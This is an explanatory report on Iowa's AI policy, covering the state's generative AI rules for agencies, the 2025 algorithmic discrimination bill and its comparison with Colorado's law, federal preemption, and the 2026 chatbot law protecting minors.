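# Iowa's AI policy: state agency rules, the 2025 algorithmic discrimination bill and federal preemption

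## How Iowa makes AI rules, and where matters stood before March 2025

Iowa is a Midwestern US state of about 3.2 million people. Its legislature can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by statute, its Department of Management (DOM) sets technology policy for state agencies, and its attorney general can sue businesses under a general consumer protection law. In 2025 the DOM issued binding rules on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. A committee of the Iowa House approved a bill against algorithmic discrimination, in which the use of an AI system leads to unfavorable treatment of people because of a protected trait such as race or sex, but the bill went no further. Congress meanwhile considered a moratorium on state enforcement of AI laws, initially proposed to last ten years.

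In March 2025, Republicans controlled both chambers of Iowa's legislature and held all but one statewide elected office, including the governorship under Kim Reynolds, according to the Sun Courier's *Funnel week 2025* (2025). They also held both of Iowa's US Senate seats and all four of its US House seats. Because the party controlled Congress and the White House too, any dispute between Iowa and Washington over AI that year was mostly among Republicans.

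### Who can set the rules

The legislature, formally the General Assembly, has a 100-member House and a 50-member Senate. Its statutes can bind anyone in the state, including private companies. Requiring employers to test a hiring model for bias, for example, normally takes a statute.

The DOM has narrower authority but can act without a vote of the legislature. The department has long run the state budget. It took full charge of information technology in 2024, when legislators abolished the Office of the Chief Information Officer and transferred its duties to the department, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *State Budget Processes and Information Technology Bill* (2024). Under the Iowa Code's *Information technology services* section, the chief information officer adopts policies that bind every "Supported Entity" but are only best practice for other public bodies.

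A Supported Entity is a unit of state government such as a department, board, commission or independent agency. The Iowa Code's *Definitions* section excludes the offices of the governor and other elected officers, the legislature, the courts, cities, counties, community colleges and the Board of Regents, which governs the state universities. A DOM policy therefore binds the Department of Revenue but not the University of Iowa, a county sheriff or a judge.

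The governor appoints the DOM's director and supervises the department, yet the governor's office need not follow its technology policies. Under the Iowa Administrative Code (2025), that office and those of the other elected officers must still consider the requirements, consult before they buy technology, and report their decisions in writing. The DOM inherited this rule from the office that legislators abolished. The DOM cited another rule in the same chapter as its authority for the generative AI policy, which took effect on March 31, 2025 (State of Iowa, 2025).

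The attorney general's power over AI comes from an older law, the Iowa Code's *Consumer frauds* section, which prohibits deception and unfair practices in connection with the sale, lease or advertisement of merchandise, including services. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial, unavoidable injury that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Deception is conduct with a tendency to mislead a substantial number of consumers about a material fact, and the attorney general does not have to show that anyone was misled. A seller who advertises a product's performance must have had a reasonable basis for the claim at the time, and the seller must prove it. An AI vendor that advertised its software as unbiased without ever testing it would therefore risk liability.

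The attorney general enforces the law in court and can seek an injunction, reimbursement for consumers, and a civil penalty of up to $40,000 per violation, according to the statutory text in the Iowa Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Attorney Gen. of Iowa v. Autor*. The defendants in such a suit argued that penalties of that size entitled them to a jury. The court unanimously disagreed, as Iowa Appeals reported. This route is limited because a suit comes after the harm, and the general ban on deception and unfairness does not require a company to test a system before using it. The ban is also tied to sales and advertising, so it would be hard to apply to a job applicant whom a model screened out.

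### From study bill to statute

Only legislators and legislative committees can introduce bills in Iowa. Many proposals begin as study bills, drafts that a committee uses to gauge reactions to an idea before the draft becomes a formal bill. Committee chairs, the governor and state agencies can have study bills drafted, according to the State of Iowa's *The General Assembly*, a guide for legislators. House study bills have the prefix HSB, and Senate study bills have the prefix SSB.

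The committee chair appoints a subcommittee, usually a handful of members, to review the text and report back. The full committee then votes. If the committee approves the draft, it becomes a bill under the committee's name and receives a file number, with the prefix HF in the House or SF in the Senate. For example, FastDemocracy's *HSB 599* (2024) lists a draft on AI in elections that began as House Study Bill 599 on January 23, 2024, and became House File 2549 on February 15, the day of the committee's report.

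A file number makes a bill eligible for debate but does not guarantee it, because the chamber's majority leader decides which bills to call up. A bill needs at least 51 votes to pass the House or 26 to pass the Senate, regardless of absences. It then goes through subcommittee, committee and floor votes in the other chamber, and both chambers must approve the same text before it goes to the governor. News reports often describe a bill as "advancing" when a committee approves it, which happens early in this process.

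Most bills fail because they miss a deadline in the legislative calendar. Each session has two deadlines, called funnels, by which most bills must clear a committee to stay eligible. In 2025, a bill had to clear a committee in its own chamber by March 7 and one in the opposite chamber by April 4. From April 14, the chambers could take up only certain classes of business, including spending bills, bills already passed by both chambers and unfinished business, according to the Iowa General Assembly's *2025 Iowa Legislative Session Timetable* (2025). The Gazette (2025) reported that legislators had introduced 2,031 pieces of legislation by the March deadline. House Study Bill 294, the bill on algorithmic discrimination, was introduced on March 4, three days before that deadline.

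The funnel is a rule that the legislature made for itself. It exempts tax, spending and government oversight bills, as well as bills that the majority and minority leaders of a chamber sponsor together. A bill that misses the funnel can no longer advance by the ordinary route that session, but, as the Sun Courier noted, legislators can still attach its language to a live bill as an amendment.

### A bank, a vendor and a loan applicant

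Suppose a bank in Cedar Rapids buys a model that scores loan applications. A software vendor built the model from records of several hundred thousand past loans. The bank enters each applicant's income, debts, job history and address. The model returns a score from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to people who score 60 or more.

The vendor left race out of the data, but where neighborhoods are segregated, an address still carries information about race. If past lenders gave people in some neighborhoods worse terms, and more of those borrowers defaulted as a result, the model will have learned to give applicants at those addresses lower scores. Two applicants with the same income and debts then get different scores, and only one gets the loan. This is algorithmic discrimination, and it can happen without anyone at the bank or the vendor intending it.

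Under the 2025 bill, the loan decision is a consequential decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A system that makes such a decision, or would likely alter its outcome, is a high-risk AI system. The vendor is the developer because it built the system, and a firm that substantially modified the system would also be a developer. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system.

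The two have separate duties because each knows something the other does not. The vendor knows what data went into the model, but only the bank sees its applicants and who gets a loan, and it often cannot look inside the model. The bank can also do harm with a model that works well elsewhere, for example by using a system built for car loans to score farm loans. If a legislature puts every duty on the bank, the bank must answer for data it has never seen, but if the vendor has every duty, nobody has to monitor how the bank uses the product.

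Federal law has barred lenders from discriminating by race since the 1970s, whether a loan officer or a computer makes the decision. Laws aimed at algorithmic discrimination typically add preventive duties, such as testing a system, documenting it and telling applicants about it. Legislatures in nine states had passed bills to prevent or reduce such discrimination in areas including lending, housing and employment, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *State of Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026). Legislators decide separately which traits a law protects. On February 28, 2025, a week before the funnel, Reynolds signed a law removing gender identity from the traits protected by the Iowa Civil Rights Act.

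### How federal law can displace state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law.

Congress can preempt state law directly by passing a statute that bars states from enforcing certain kinds of laws. Suppose Iowa had required the Cedar Rapids bank to test its model, and Congress then barred states from enforcing AI laws. Iowa's statute would remain on the books, but if the attorney general sued the bank under it, the bank could invoke the federal ban and have the case dismissed. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the US Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to legislate. A preemption statute has to regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a right to operate free of certain state rules.

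Congress can also attach a condition to federal money, as it did with the drinking age. In 1984 it passed a law withholding a small share of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). A state that dislikes such a condition can refuse the money and keep its own law. The bank in the example would then have no defense in court, because the condition binds only states that accept the funds. The larger the sum, the less free a state is to refuse. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) the court held that Congress had coerced states by threatening to withhold all their existing Medicaid funds, the federal money for poor people's health care.

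A direct federal ban on state AI laws leads to arguments about what the federal statute covers. If Congress instead attaches a condition to federal funding, state officials have to decide whether their AI law is worth losing the money. Members of Congress tried both approaches in 2025 as they rewrote the moratorium.

### What Iowa had tried by the end of 2024

Iowa enacted two statutes on sexual deepfakes in 2024. *House File 2240* (Iowa General Assembly, 2024) extended the crime of harassment to nude or sexual images altered to depict a recognizable person without consent. *Senate File 2243* (Iowa General Assembly, 2024) extended the law on sexual exploitation of minors to created or altered images of an identifiable child. Reynolds approved the Senate bill on April 10 (Reynolds, 2024) and the House bill on April 19. Both took effect on July 1, according to Orrick, a law firm that tracks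 AI legislation.

Representative Helena Hayes, a Republican, told the House that AI had made such images more realistic and far easier to produce, according to News From The States' *Bills addressing AI-created porn, misleading content pass Iowa House* (2024). But neither statute mentions AI. Each applies to altered images regardless of the tool used to make them, which helps explain why the Legislative Services Agency could call a 2026 act the first Iowa law to address AI directly. In 2024, legislators also put $2.8 million into college programs in AI, cybersecurity and related fields, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Iowa*.

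The House passed a version of the Iowa General Assembly's elections bill, *House File 2549* (2024), that would have barred AI from the machines that mark and count ballots. The bill defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. Read literally, that definition might cover an ordinary scanner that determines whether a voter has filled in an oval.

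The bill would also have required campaign material made with AI to carry a disclosure. Separately, material with a "materially deceptive depiction" of a candidate would have needed a statement that it had been manipulated. The definition was so broad that it covered changing the brightness or contrast of a candidate's photograph. Within 90 days of an election, distributing a deepfake meant to deceive voters or injure a candidate would have been a crime unless it carried a disclosure. The bill made exceptions for satire and for news coverage that flagged the falsehood. A first offense would generally have been a misdemeanor, with up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat within five years would have been a felony. Legislative analysts expected the state's campaign ethics board to need one more attorney, at $77,000 a year, according to the Iowa Legislature's *False Election Materials,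 Prohibition*.

The House passed the bill 93 to 1 on March 6, 2024. The Senate received it the next day and referred it to the State Government Committee, where three senators were named to a subcommittee on March 11. Hanson (2024) reported in *House-passed bill cracks down on ‘deep fake’ campaign ads* that the bill needed the committee's approval by Friday, March 15, to survive the second funnel deadline. LegiScan's *IA HF2549* (2024) shows no subcommittee recommendation, committee vote or Senate floor vote, and its last entry is a fiscal note of March 13. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the bill as dead.

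That history doesn't include a reason for the outcome, which is weak evidence of the Senate's position on regulating AI. House Republicans sent the Senate hundreds of bills that it did not take up that year, according to News From The States' *The 2024 legislative session* (2024), and Jack Whitver, the Senate majority leader, said in March 2024 that Iowa did not need so many bills. House File 2549 could not carry over into 2025 because 2024 was the second year of a two-year General Assembly. Supporters had to start again with a new draft, and the first division of Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 294* (2025) again covered election materials.

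## The March 2025 bill on algorithmic discrimination, and what passed instead

Representative Ray Sorensen, a Republican from Greenfield who chaired the House Economic Growth and Technology Committee, introduced House Study Bill 294 on March 4, 2025. The bill had two divisions. A short one dealt with campaign material, and the other would have added a chapter on algorithmic discrimination to the Iowa Code and imposed duties on companies that build or use high-risk AI systems.

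The election division would have required anyone who published AI-generated material urging a vote for or against a candidate or ballot issue to include the words "this material was generated using artificial intelligence." A willful violation would have been a serious misdemeanor, with up to a year in jail and a fine of $430 to $2,560. The division left out the rules on deceptive depictions in House File 2549, the elections bill that died in the Senate in 2024. It also set no minimum for how much of the material AI had to generate, so a campaign flyer written by a chatbot would apparently have needed the same label as a faked video of an opponent.

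### Which systems and decisions the bill covered

Under the bill, algorithmic discrimination occurs when a company's use of AI "results in unfavorable treatment" of people because of their race, color, religion, creed, national origin, sex, sexual orientation, age or disability, whether actual or perceived. The list omits gender identity. Four days earlier, Reynolds had signed the law removing it from the Iowa Civil Rights Act. The definition excludes AI that a company uses solely to test for discrimination, or solely to widen its applicant pool for the sake of diversity.

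Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, so the bill's reach depends on its list of consequential decisions. The list covers pardons, parole, probation and release; education; employment; financial and lending services; essential government services; health care; insurance; and legal services. The Cedar Rapids bank's scoring model qualifies as high-risk because the score alone determines who gets a loan.

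### What the vendor and the bank would have had to do

Both companies would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Under this standard, which comes from negligence law, a company must take the precautions that a sensible company would take in its position, but it does not have to guarantee that no discrimination occurs.

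As the developer, the vendor would have had to give the bank documents summarizing the model's training data (several hundred thousand past loans) and describing its known limitations, including the risk that an address carries information about race. The vendor would also have had to explain how it tested for bias before the sale and how the bank should use and monitor the scores. On its website, it would have had to post a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of discrimination.

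The vendor would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general if its later testing showed that the model had probably discriminated, or if the bank sent it a credible report of discrimination. It could have withheld trade secrets from the documents and disclosures, so it might have warned the bank about addresses in general terms without revealing how much weight the model gave them.

The bank, as the deployer, would have needed a risk management program that named the people and procedures it relied on to find and reduce discrimination. It would have had to consider published standards when designing the program, such as the AI risk management framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would also have had to complete an impact assessment, a written account of the model's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards. One assessment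 could have covered several comparable systems, and an assessment written for another law would have counted if it was similar enough.

The bank could have started scoring applicants before finishing the assessment, which was due 90 days after the model became available for use. It would then have had to review the model at least once a year to make sure it was not discriminating, and to keep the latest assessment and supporting records for three years after it last used the model. The bill did not prescribe a particular test for discrimination. For loans other than home loans, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about race, so the bank would probably have had to estimate it, for example from names and neighborhoods.

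A deployer would also have had to tell people when they were interacting with an AI system, unless that was obvious. This would have done little for the bank's applicants, because someone who hands an application to a loan officer, who then runs the model, arguably never interacts with it. The bank could have turned that person down without mentioning the score.

### Presumptions, cures and penalties

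A company that completed its listed tasks and followed any rules the attorney general adopted would have gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise in court. Suppose the bank's assessment identified the problem with addresses, and the bank made one small adjustment to the model. The presumption would protect the bank unless the attorney general could show that it had still not used reasonable care, for instance because the bank's own annual review found that the adjustment had not worked.

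Only the attorney general could have enforced the chapter. Before suing, the office would have had to send the company a notice describing the violation and the steps needed to cure it, and the company would then have had 90 days to take those steps. The attorney general could presumably have asked the bank to reconsider the applicants it had refused as well as to fix the model. An uncured violation would have counted as an unlawful practice under the state's consumer fraud law, with a civil penalty of up to $40,000 per violation. The bill does not specify whether 100 wrongly refused applicants would count as one violation or 100, so the maximum penalty could have been either $40,000 or $4 million.

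Other provisions would have made a lawsuit harder. The attorney general would have had to consult the state Department of Health and Human Services and wait if someone had already filed a complaint there about the same conduct. A company would have had a defense if it had found the violation through user feedback, internal review or deliberate attempts to make the system fail, had fixed it, and had otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

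A refused applicant could not have sued under the chapter, but the bill would have left existing civil rights and lending claims intact. A company could not have used the bill's new presumption to defend against those claims.

### Gaps in the draft, and the comparison with Colorado

Much of the bill's wording closely matches Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes the Colorado law as one of the first comprehensive state AI laws. Several weaknesses in the Iowa draft are easiest to see where the two texts differ.

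Colorado's act listed housing among its consequential decisions, but Iowa's bill did not. Two of the Iowa bill's exclusions still mention housing. They exempt certain work for federal agencies, and AI that the federal government acquires, unless the system is high-risk and used in decisions about "employment or housing." A system that only screens tenants would not be high-risk under the Iowa definition, so the mention of housing has almost no effect. The same phrase appears in Colorado's act, which does cover housing. Iowa's drafters may have cut housing from the main list and missed the later references, or dropped it by accident. Under the bill, a landlord in Cedar Rapids could have used AI to reject tenants without any of the duties a bank would have had for loans.

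The exemption for chatbots was a bigger gap. The Iowa bill excluded any technology that converses in natural language to inform, recommend or generate content, provided that a usage policy prohibited unlawful content. Colorado had similar exemptions for chatbots, databases and spreadsheets, but they didn't apply when the product made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The Iowa bill omitted that condition. An employer could have pasted 200 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, asked for the best ten and stayed outside the bill, while a competitor with purpose-built hiring software would have needed an impact assessment. The bill also exempted systems intended only for a "preparatory task", and a company might have described almost any score that a human later looks at as preparatory.

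It is also unclear whether the bill applied to the government. Its inclusion of parole and essential government services suggests that the drafters had public bodies in mind. But the bill defined a deployer as a "person doing business in this state." Iowa's general statutory definition of a person includes government agencies, yet a parole board does not do business in the ordinary sense. A company that sold risk-scoring software to a parole board would have had duties as a developer, while the board might have had none. The DOM's generative AI policy, which took effect later that month, separately bans discrimination by the agencies it binds.

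Colorado's definition of discrimination covered unlawful differential treatment "or impact." Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face harms one group more than others. If the bank's model approved 70 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants with similar finances, that gap could have counted as discrimination in Colorado, provided lending law made it unlawful. Iowa's text does not mention impact, and the bank would have argued that it refused people because of their addresses, not their race. The attorney general could have replied that the address stood in for race and that the words "results in" make intent irrelevant, and a court could have accepted either argument.

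The Iowa definition was also broader than Colorado's in that it did not require the unfavorable treatment to be unlawful. Insurance law generally allows an insurer's model to reject a 90-year-old for life insurance because of age, but the bill's definition appears to cover that rejection.

Small businesses would have had less relief under the Iowa bill than under Colorado's law. Colorado exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk program and the impact assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. The Iowa bill would only have had deployers consider their size when designing the program. Colorado also treated banks as compliant if their regulators already imposed equivalent rules on AI, and the Iowa bill had no matching provision.

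The Iowa bill would also have given individuals fewer rights. Under Colorado's act, a person who received an adverse decision was to get the reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The Iowa bill contains none of these rights. Federal law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, so the omission would have mattered more to a rejected job applicant than to the bank's customers.

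Colorado's act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court. A magistrate judge stayed enforcement, and the legislature then passed a replacement by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel. Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and recordkeeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It also provides for human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

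On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC* that the new law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Its details remain in dispute. The US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to give businesses at least 12 months after it publishes final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations urged the state to strengthen the rules.

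### How the bill stopped

The Iowa bill went through committee in two days. A subcommittee of Sorensen, Austin Baeth and Wood met at 8 a.m. on March 6 and recommended passage. The full committee approved the bill 18 to 3 the same day, according to LegiPlex's *Iowa House Bill HSB294*. The first funnel deadline was the next day.

The approved draft still needed a file number. The Iowa Legislature's *House Journal* (2025) for March 7 lists 70 new House files, none of which concerns AI. One came from Sorensen's committee, but it was about small businesses. The list alone is weak evidence, because a committee can take longer than a day to file a bill. But LegiPlex's history, which covers the 2025–2026 General Assembly, and BillTrack50's *IA HSB294* both end with the committee vote. The House therefore never debated the bill, and it never reached the Senate. Neither record names the three members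 who voted no or lists lobbyists' declarations for or against the bill.

House leaders gave no public reason for leaving the bill there, but comments in committee may help explain why. Western Iowa Today (2025) reported that Sorensen, who was managing the bill, called it a "work in progress." Baeth, a Democrat from Des Moines, voted for it but warned that a similar law in Colorado "is not going well" and suggested that Iowa might wait a year and learn from others' mistakes. With the funnel a day away, some members probably voted yes to keep the subject under consideration rather than to make this text law, so the 18 to 3 margin is weak evidence of support for the bill's duties.

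Baeth's remark about Colorado holds up well as a political forecast, since legislators there first delayed the act and then replaced it. But the act never took effect, so there is no evidence from Colorado on whether compulsory impact assessments reduce discrimination or what they cost.

### The argument over the bill

The Technology Association of Iowa, a trade group, worked with Sorensen on the bill during the session. On April 29 it announced an AI policy subcommittee, formed in response to House Study Bill 294 to protect businesses from "premature or overly burdensome regulation" (*TAI Establishes AI Policy Subcommittee to Guide Iowa’s Innovation Future*, 2025). Mollie Ross, a vice president of the association, told innovationIOWA that the bill was very broad and heavy on reporting requirements (*New TAI subcommittee to shape artificial intelligence policy*). She preferred laws about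 specific uses of AI and warned that loose definitions have unintended consequences.

The association has a stake in the issue. The subcommittee's members are technology executives and lobbyists from industries including finance, health care and manufacturing, and the bill would have covered many companies in those industries as developers or deployers. The complaint about definitions is still fair, given the chatbot exemption and the life insurance example. The complaint about paperwork is harder to judge. A bank with a compliance department could have reused assessments it already writes, but a small employer that bought one hiring tool would have needed a full risk program.

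Supporters of such laws argue that rejected applicants can't easily detect discrimination. Someone turned down for a loan sees only their own refusal, but finding the discrimination requires comparing thousands of decisions, and the bank holds those records. Existing law lets the applicant sue, but the applicant must first suspect discrimination. House Study Bill 294 would have required both the bank and its AI vendor to look for patterns of discrimination, write down what they found and keep the records. The attorney general could have demanded the vendor's documents in an investigation.

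That argument supports the core of the bill better than the draft as written. Under that draft, applicants would often not have learned that a model scored them, and employers could have avoided the duties by using a general-purpose chatbot. The moratorium that Congress took up two months later would, if enacted, probably also have kept Iowa from enforcing such a law.

### The chatbot law of 2026

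Sorensen chose a narrower subject in the next session. House Study Bill 647 would have required age verification by AI developers and peer-reviewed evidence of safety for chatbots that give children mental health support. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Lawmakers look to restrict AI chatbots to protect underage users*, Sorensen planned to cut the bill back further because a December 2025 executive order threatened some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules.

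The Senate passed Senate File 2417, the bill that became law, by 48 to 0 on February 24, 2026, with two members absent, according to the Iowa Legislature's *Senate Journal* (2026). The House approved it unanimously in April. Representative Austin Harris, a Republican, told the House that chatbots had encouraged people seeking mental health advice to harm themselves, as reported in Government Technology's *Iowa Bill Restricting AI Chatbots Heads to Governor’s Desk*. Reynolds signed the bill, and the Office of the Governor of Iowa (2026) included it in a list of new laws published on May 3. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency calls it the General Assembly's first law that directly addresses AI.

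The law covers "conversational AI services," meaning publicly available AI whose primary purpose is to simulate human conversation. The 2025 bill would have exempted most of these products. The law does not cover customer service bots, voice assistants, tools confined to a narrow topic, software for a business's internal use, or loan-scoring models like the one in Cedar Rapids.

Most of the duties in the enrolled text of the Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2417* protect minors. A chatbot operator must tell minors that they are talking to AI, with either a permanent notice or one that appears at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours. It may not give them points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. It must take reasonable measures to prevent sexual content for minors and to prevent statements that would make a reasonable person think the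 chatbot is human, such as a claim to be sentient. It must also offer privacy and account controls to minors and to the parents of children under 13.

The law defines a minor as someone the operator knows or is reasonably certain is under 18. It does not require operators to check ages, so a company that never asks may have no more duties to a 15-year-old than to an adult.

Some duties apply whatever the user's age. Operators must have a protocol for prompts about suicide or self-harm that includes reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service. They may not knowingly program a chatbot to present itself as a provider of professional psychological care. They must also disclose that the service is AI if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human.

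The association that had objected to the 2025 bill welcomed this one. Ross was "incredibly proud" of it, according to Rossi (2026) in *TAI*. It is the kind of law Ross had asked for, limited to one type of product. Its penalties are also lower. A violator faces an injunction and must pay either actual damages or $1,000 per violation up to $500,000 per operator, whichever is greater. Under the 2025 bill, thirteen violations at the maximum of $40,000 each would have exceeded that cap.

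The attorney general enforces the law and must write rules to administer it. Users cannot sue under it. The law took effect on July 1, 2026, but its requirements apply only from July 1, 2027, according to LegiPlex's *Iowa Senate Bill SF2417*.

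## Rules for state agencies, from March 2025

House Study Bill 294 was mainly about companies, and it was unclear whether it applied to government bodies. On March 31, 2025, the state's chief information officer (CIO), who works within the DOM, approved a separate policy on generative AI for state agencies, which took effect the same day. Under the Iowa Administrative Code's *Information Technology Governance* (2026), anyone may propose a technology requirement, and the CIO may adopt it after seeking comments from the agencies it would bind.

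The Iowa Department of Management's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) applies to the employees and contractors of every Supported Entity and to outside firms that work on an agency's behalf. Each agency's leaders must set up their own procedures for following it.

Only the CIO can grant a waiver. The head of the agency must sign the request, propose another way to satisfy the requirement, and attach an outside audit or report that compares the agency's preferred product with what the DOM can provide. The CIO must find that the waiver is in the state's best interests, keep it as narrow as possible, and normally make it temporary. The CIO has 120 days to decide, or 150 with good cause. If the CIO refuses, the agency has seven days to appeal to the DOM's director.

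### Versions of the policy

The DOM's document history gives March 31, 2025, as the policy's issue date. A test page from the State of Iowa (2024), on a site where staff practice editing web pages, is dated May 8, 2024, and has the policy's title and headings but none of its text. The listing for the policy in the State of Iowa's *DOM Book Department Policies*, on the same practice site, gives both the May 2024 date and an effective date of March 31, 2025. Staff may have reused an old page, or a draft may have existed in 2024. Neither would mean that agencies had a binding policy before March 31, 2025.

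The Iowa Department of Management (DOM) labeled the original text an interim policy. On January 14, 2026, it published version 7, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, which drops that label, numbers the sections and changes some links. The requirements, bans and definitions are the same, and the revision date line is still blank, so the version number probably counts edits to the document, not changes to the rules.

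Both texts set a review date of March 31, 2026. In late July 2026, the State of Iowa's policy website still listed the January text. The DOM may have reviewed the policy and left it unchanged.

### What employees must do

Employees need the DOM's written approval to use any freely available AI tool, such as the free version of ChatGPT. They may not use personal accounts for work at all.

An agency also needs written authorization before it enters sensitive or protected data into an AI system or uses the data to train one. Protected data includes information that state or federal law protects. Sensitive data includes internal communications, so an employee needs authorization to have a chatbot summarize even a routine email from a colleague. The policy does not prevent the DOM from authorizing one tool for a whole agency, and without such authorizations the rule would be hard to comply with.

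Employees must thoroughly check that an AI tool's output is accurate, relevant and suitable before finalizing it. They may not use it verbatim, as their sole source of reference, or as the sole basis for a final business decision. Taken literally, the ban on verbatim use apparently requires an employee to change even a correct summary before sending it, which does not make the summary more accurate.

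The rule on decisions is easy to satisfy formally, because a caseworker who reads an AI recommendation to deny a claim, glances at the file and agrees can say that the AI was not the sole basis for the decision. The duty to review the output thoroughly protects the claimant more, but the policy defines the depth of that review only as "appropriate for the task at hand."

Agencies must ask their lawyers whether to allow AI-written code. If they allow it, they must identify and reduce the security and business risks, and programmers must put a comment at the start and end of each AI-written section. The comments would help a later programmer find the code if it turned out to have a flaw. They would be much less useful in a program written mostly by AI, because they would enclose almost all of it.

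Agencies must also train their staff in ethical use, privacy and security, and the DOM must approve the curriculum first. The policy bans using AI to spread misleading information, impersonate people for deceptive purposes, infringe intellectual property or invade privacy.

The policy also bans using AI to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics such as race, gender and religion, and requires all AI technologies to comply with the Iowa Civil Rights Act (Iowa Code chapter 216). That act already applied to state agencies as employers and providers of public services, so the ban mainly lets the DOM act against an agency without waiting for someone to file a civil rights complaint.

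### A note-taker and a benefits chatbot

Suppose a state benefits agency wants an AI tool to record and summarize its meetings and a chatbot to answer the public's questions about eligibility.

The agency must first consult the DOM about buying them. Under the Iowa Administrative Code (2025), the DOM can approve a purchase, attach conditions or refuse it. After a refusal, the agency can revise the request, cancel it or seek a waiver. It must seek a waiver before it can appeal. The contracts must set out how the vendors may use Iowa's data. The agency would probably want to bar the note-taking company from training its models on the recordings.

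The note-taker also needs written authorization, because the policy lists automated note-taking and live transcription among the restricted uses of sensitive data. If staff discuss a recipient's case, the recording will probably contain protected data too. The policy bans using AI to collect sensitive personal information without consent, so the agency may need to ask for consent from the people whose information comes up. After the meeting, an employee has to check and edit the summary. Someone should also keep notes or the original recording, since the summary cannot be the only source of reference.

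People will type their incomes and medical conditions into the chatbot, so the agency needs authorization for that data as well. It must always let users leave the chatbot and either reach a person through the chat window or get a person's contact details. Staff must also be able to take over if the chatbot fails.

The review rule is harder to apply here because a chatbot answers in seconds, and no employee can check and reword every answer first. Read literally, the policy would ban most such chatbots, yet it also uses a government chatbot as an example of how to provide a human alternative. The agency could have staff write a set of approved answers for the chatbot to choose from, or ask the CIO for a waiver. The DOM might also decide that a chat reply is not a finalized output, but the text does not settle this.

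An employee must still make the final decision on each claim. But if the chatbot wrongly tells a parent that the family's income is too high, and the parent never applies, there is no decision for an employee to review. The policy makes the agency accountable for what it creates with AI, but does not specifically require the agency to test a chatbot before launch or check a sample of its answers afterward.

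### Scoring tools and the definition of AI

The policy's definition of AI includes machine learning but excludes robotic process automation, which is software that carries out routine steps such as copying data from one form to another. It also excludes "traditional data science activities," a term the policy does not define.

Suppose the benefits agency also uses a statistical model to score each claim for fraud from 0 to 100, and it investigates claims that score above 80. If the model is a regression, the agency could call it traditional data science, because statisticians have used regression for more than a century. Textbooks also teach regression as machine learning, so the DOM could just as reasonably call it AI.

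Most of the policy is about generative AI, so it probably does not apply to a fraud-scoring model, even one that clearly counts as AI. A fraud score is not obviously generated content the way a memo or an image is. The ban on discrimination may still apply, because it refers to "all AI technologies," but the duty to review outputs probably does not. If the agency instead asked a chatbot to read each claim and rate the risk of fraud, the whole policy would apply.

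Two tools that do the same job could therefore face different rules. Conventional scoring models, which House Study Bill 294 was mostly about, face fewer. The Iowa Civil Rights Act applies to the agency whichever tool it uses, but does not require an employee to review each score.

### Enforcement and evidence of use

The DOM can assess an agency's compliance, demand documents and run unannounced security tests. If it finds a violation, it sends a report to the agency's head, who has 30 days to submit a plan to fix the problem or request a waiver. If the CIO decides that a violation threatens critical information resources, the CIO can order the agency to shut down the technology involved. The policy and the governance rules set no fines, and they don't specify how an agency should discipline an employee who breaks the policy.

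The public cannot easily check whether agencies comply. The policy does not require a public inventory of AI tools, regular compliance reports or impact assessments like those in House Study Bill 294. The governance rules let the public inspect the DOM's violation reports and waiver orders, except for any confidential parts. But those records cover only the problems the DOM finds and the waivers agencies request, so they would not show which AI tools the state uses.

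The Iowa Department of Management's performance report for fiscal year 2025 has 37 measures, none of which concerns AI. It reports that 87 percent of agencies completed a general technology inventory, against a target of 100 percent. The fiscal year ended three months after the policy took effect, so a measure of AI compliance would have shown little.

There is more evidence of the Iowa Department of Management (DOM)'s plans than of results. The DOM's draft *Enterprise Information Technology Plan* (2025), from the month the policy took effect, proposed an AI center of excellence and a search for processes suited to AI. One of its measures of success was a published list of approved AI tools. The state's policy website did not include such a list in July 2026, though the DOM may keep one elsewhere. The DOM's *AI* page lists a one-hour meeting on September 30, 2025, about how the state was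 using AI, and a two-hour class on writing prompts on October 2.

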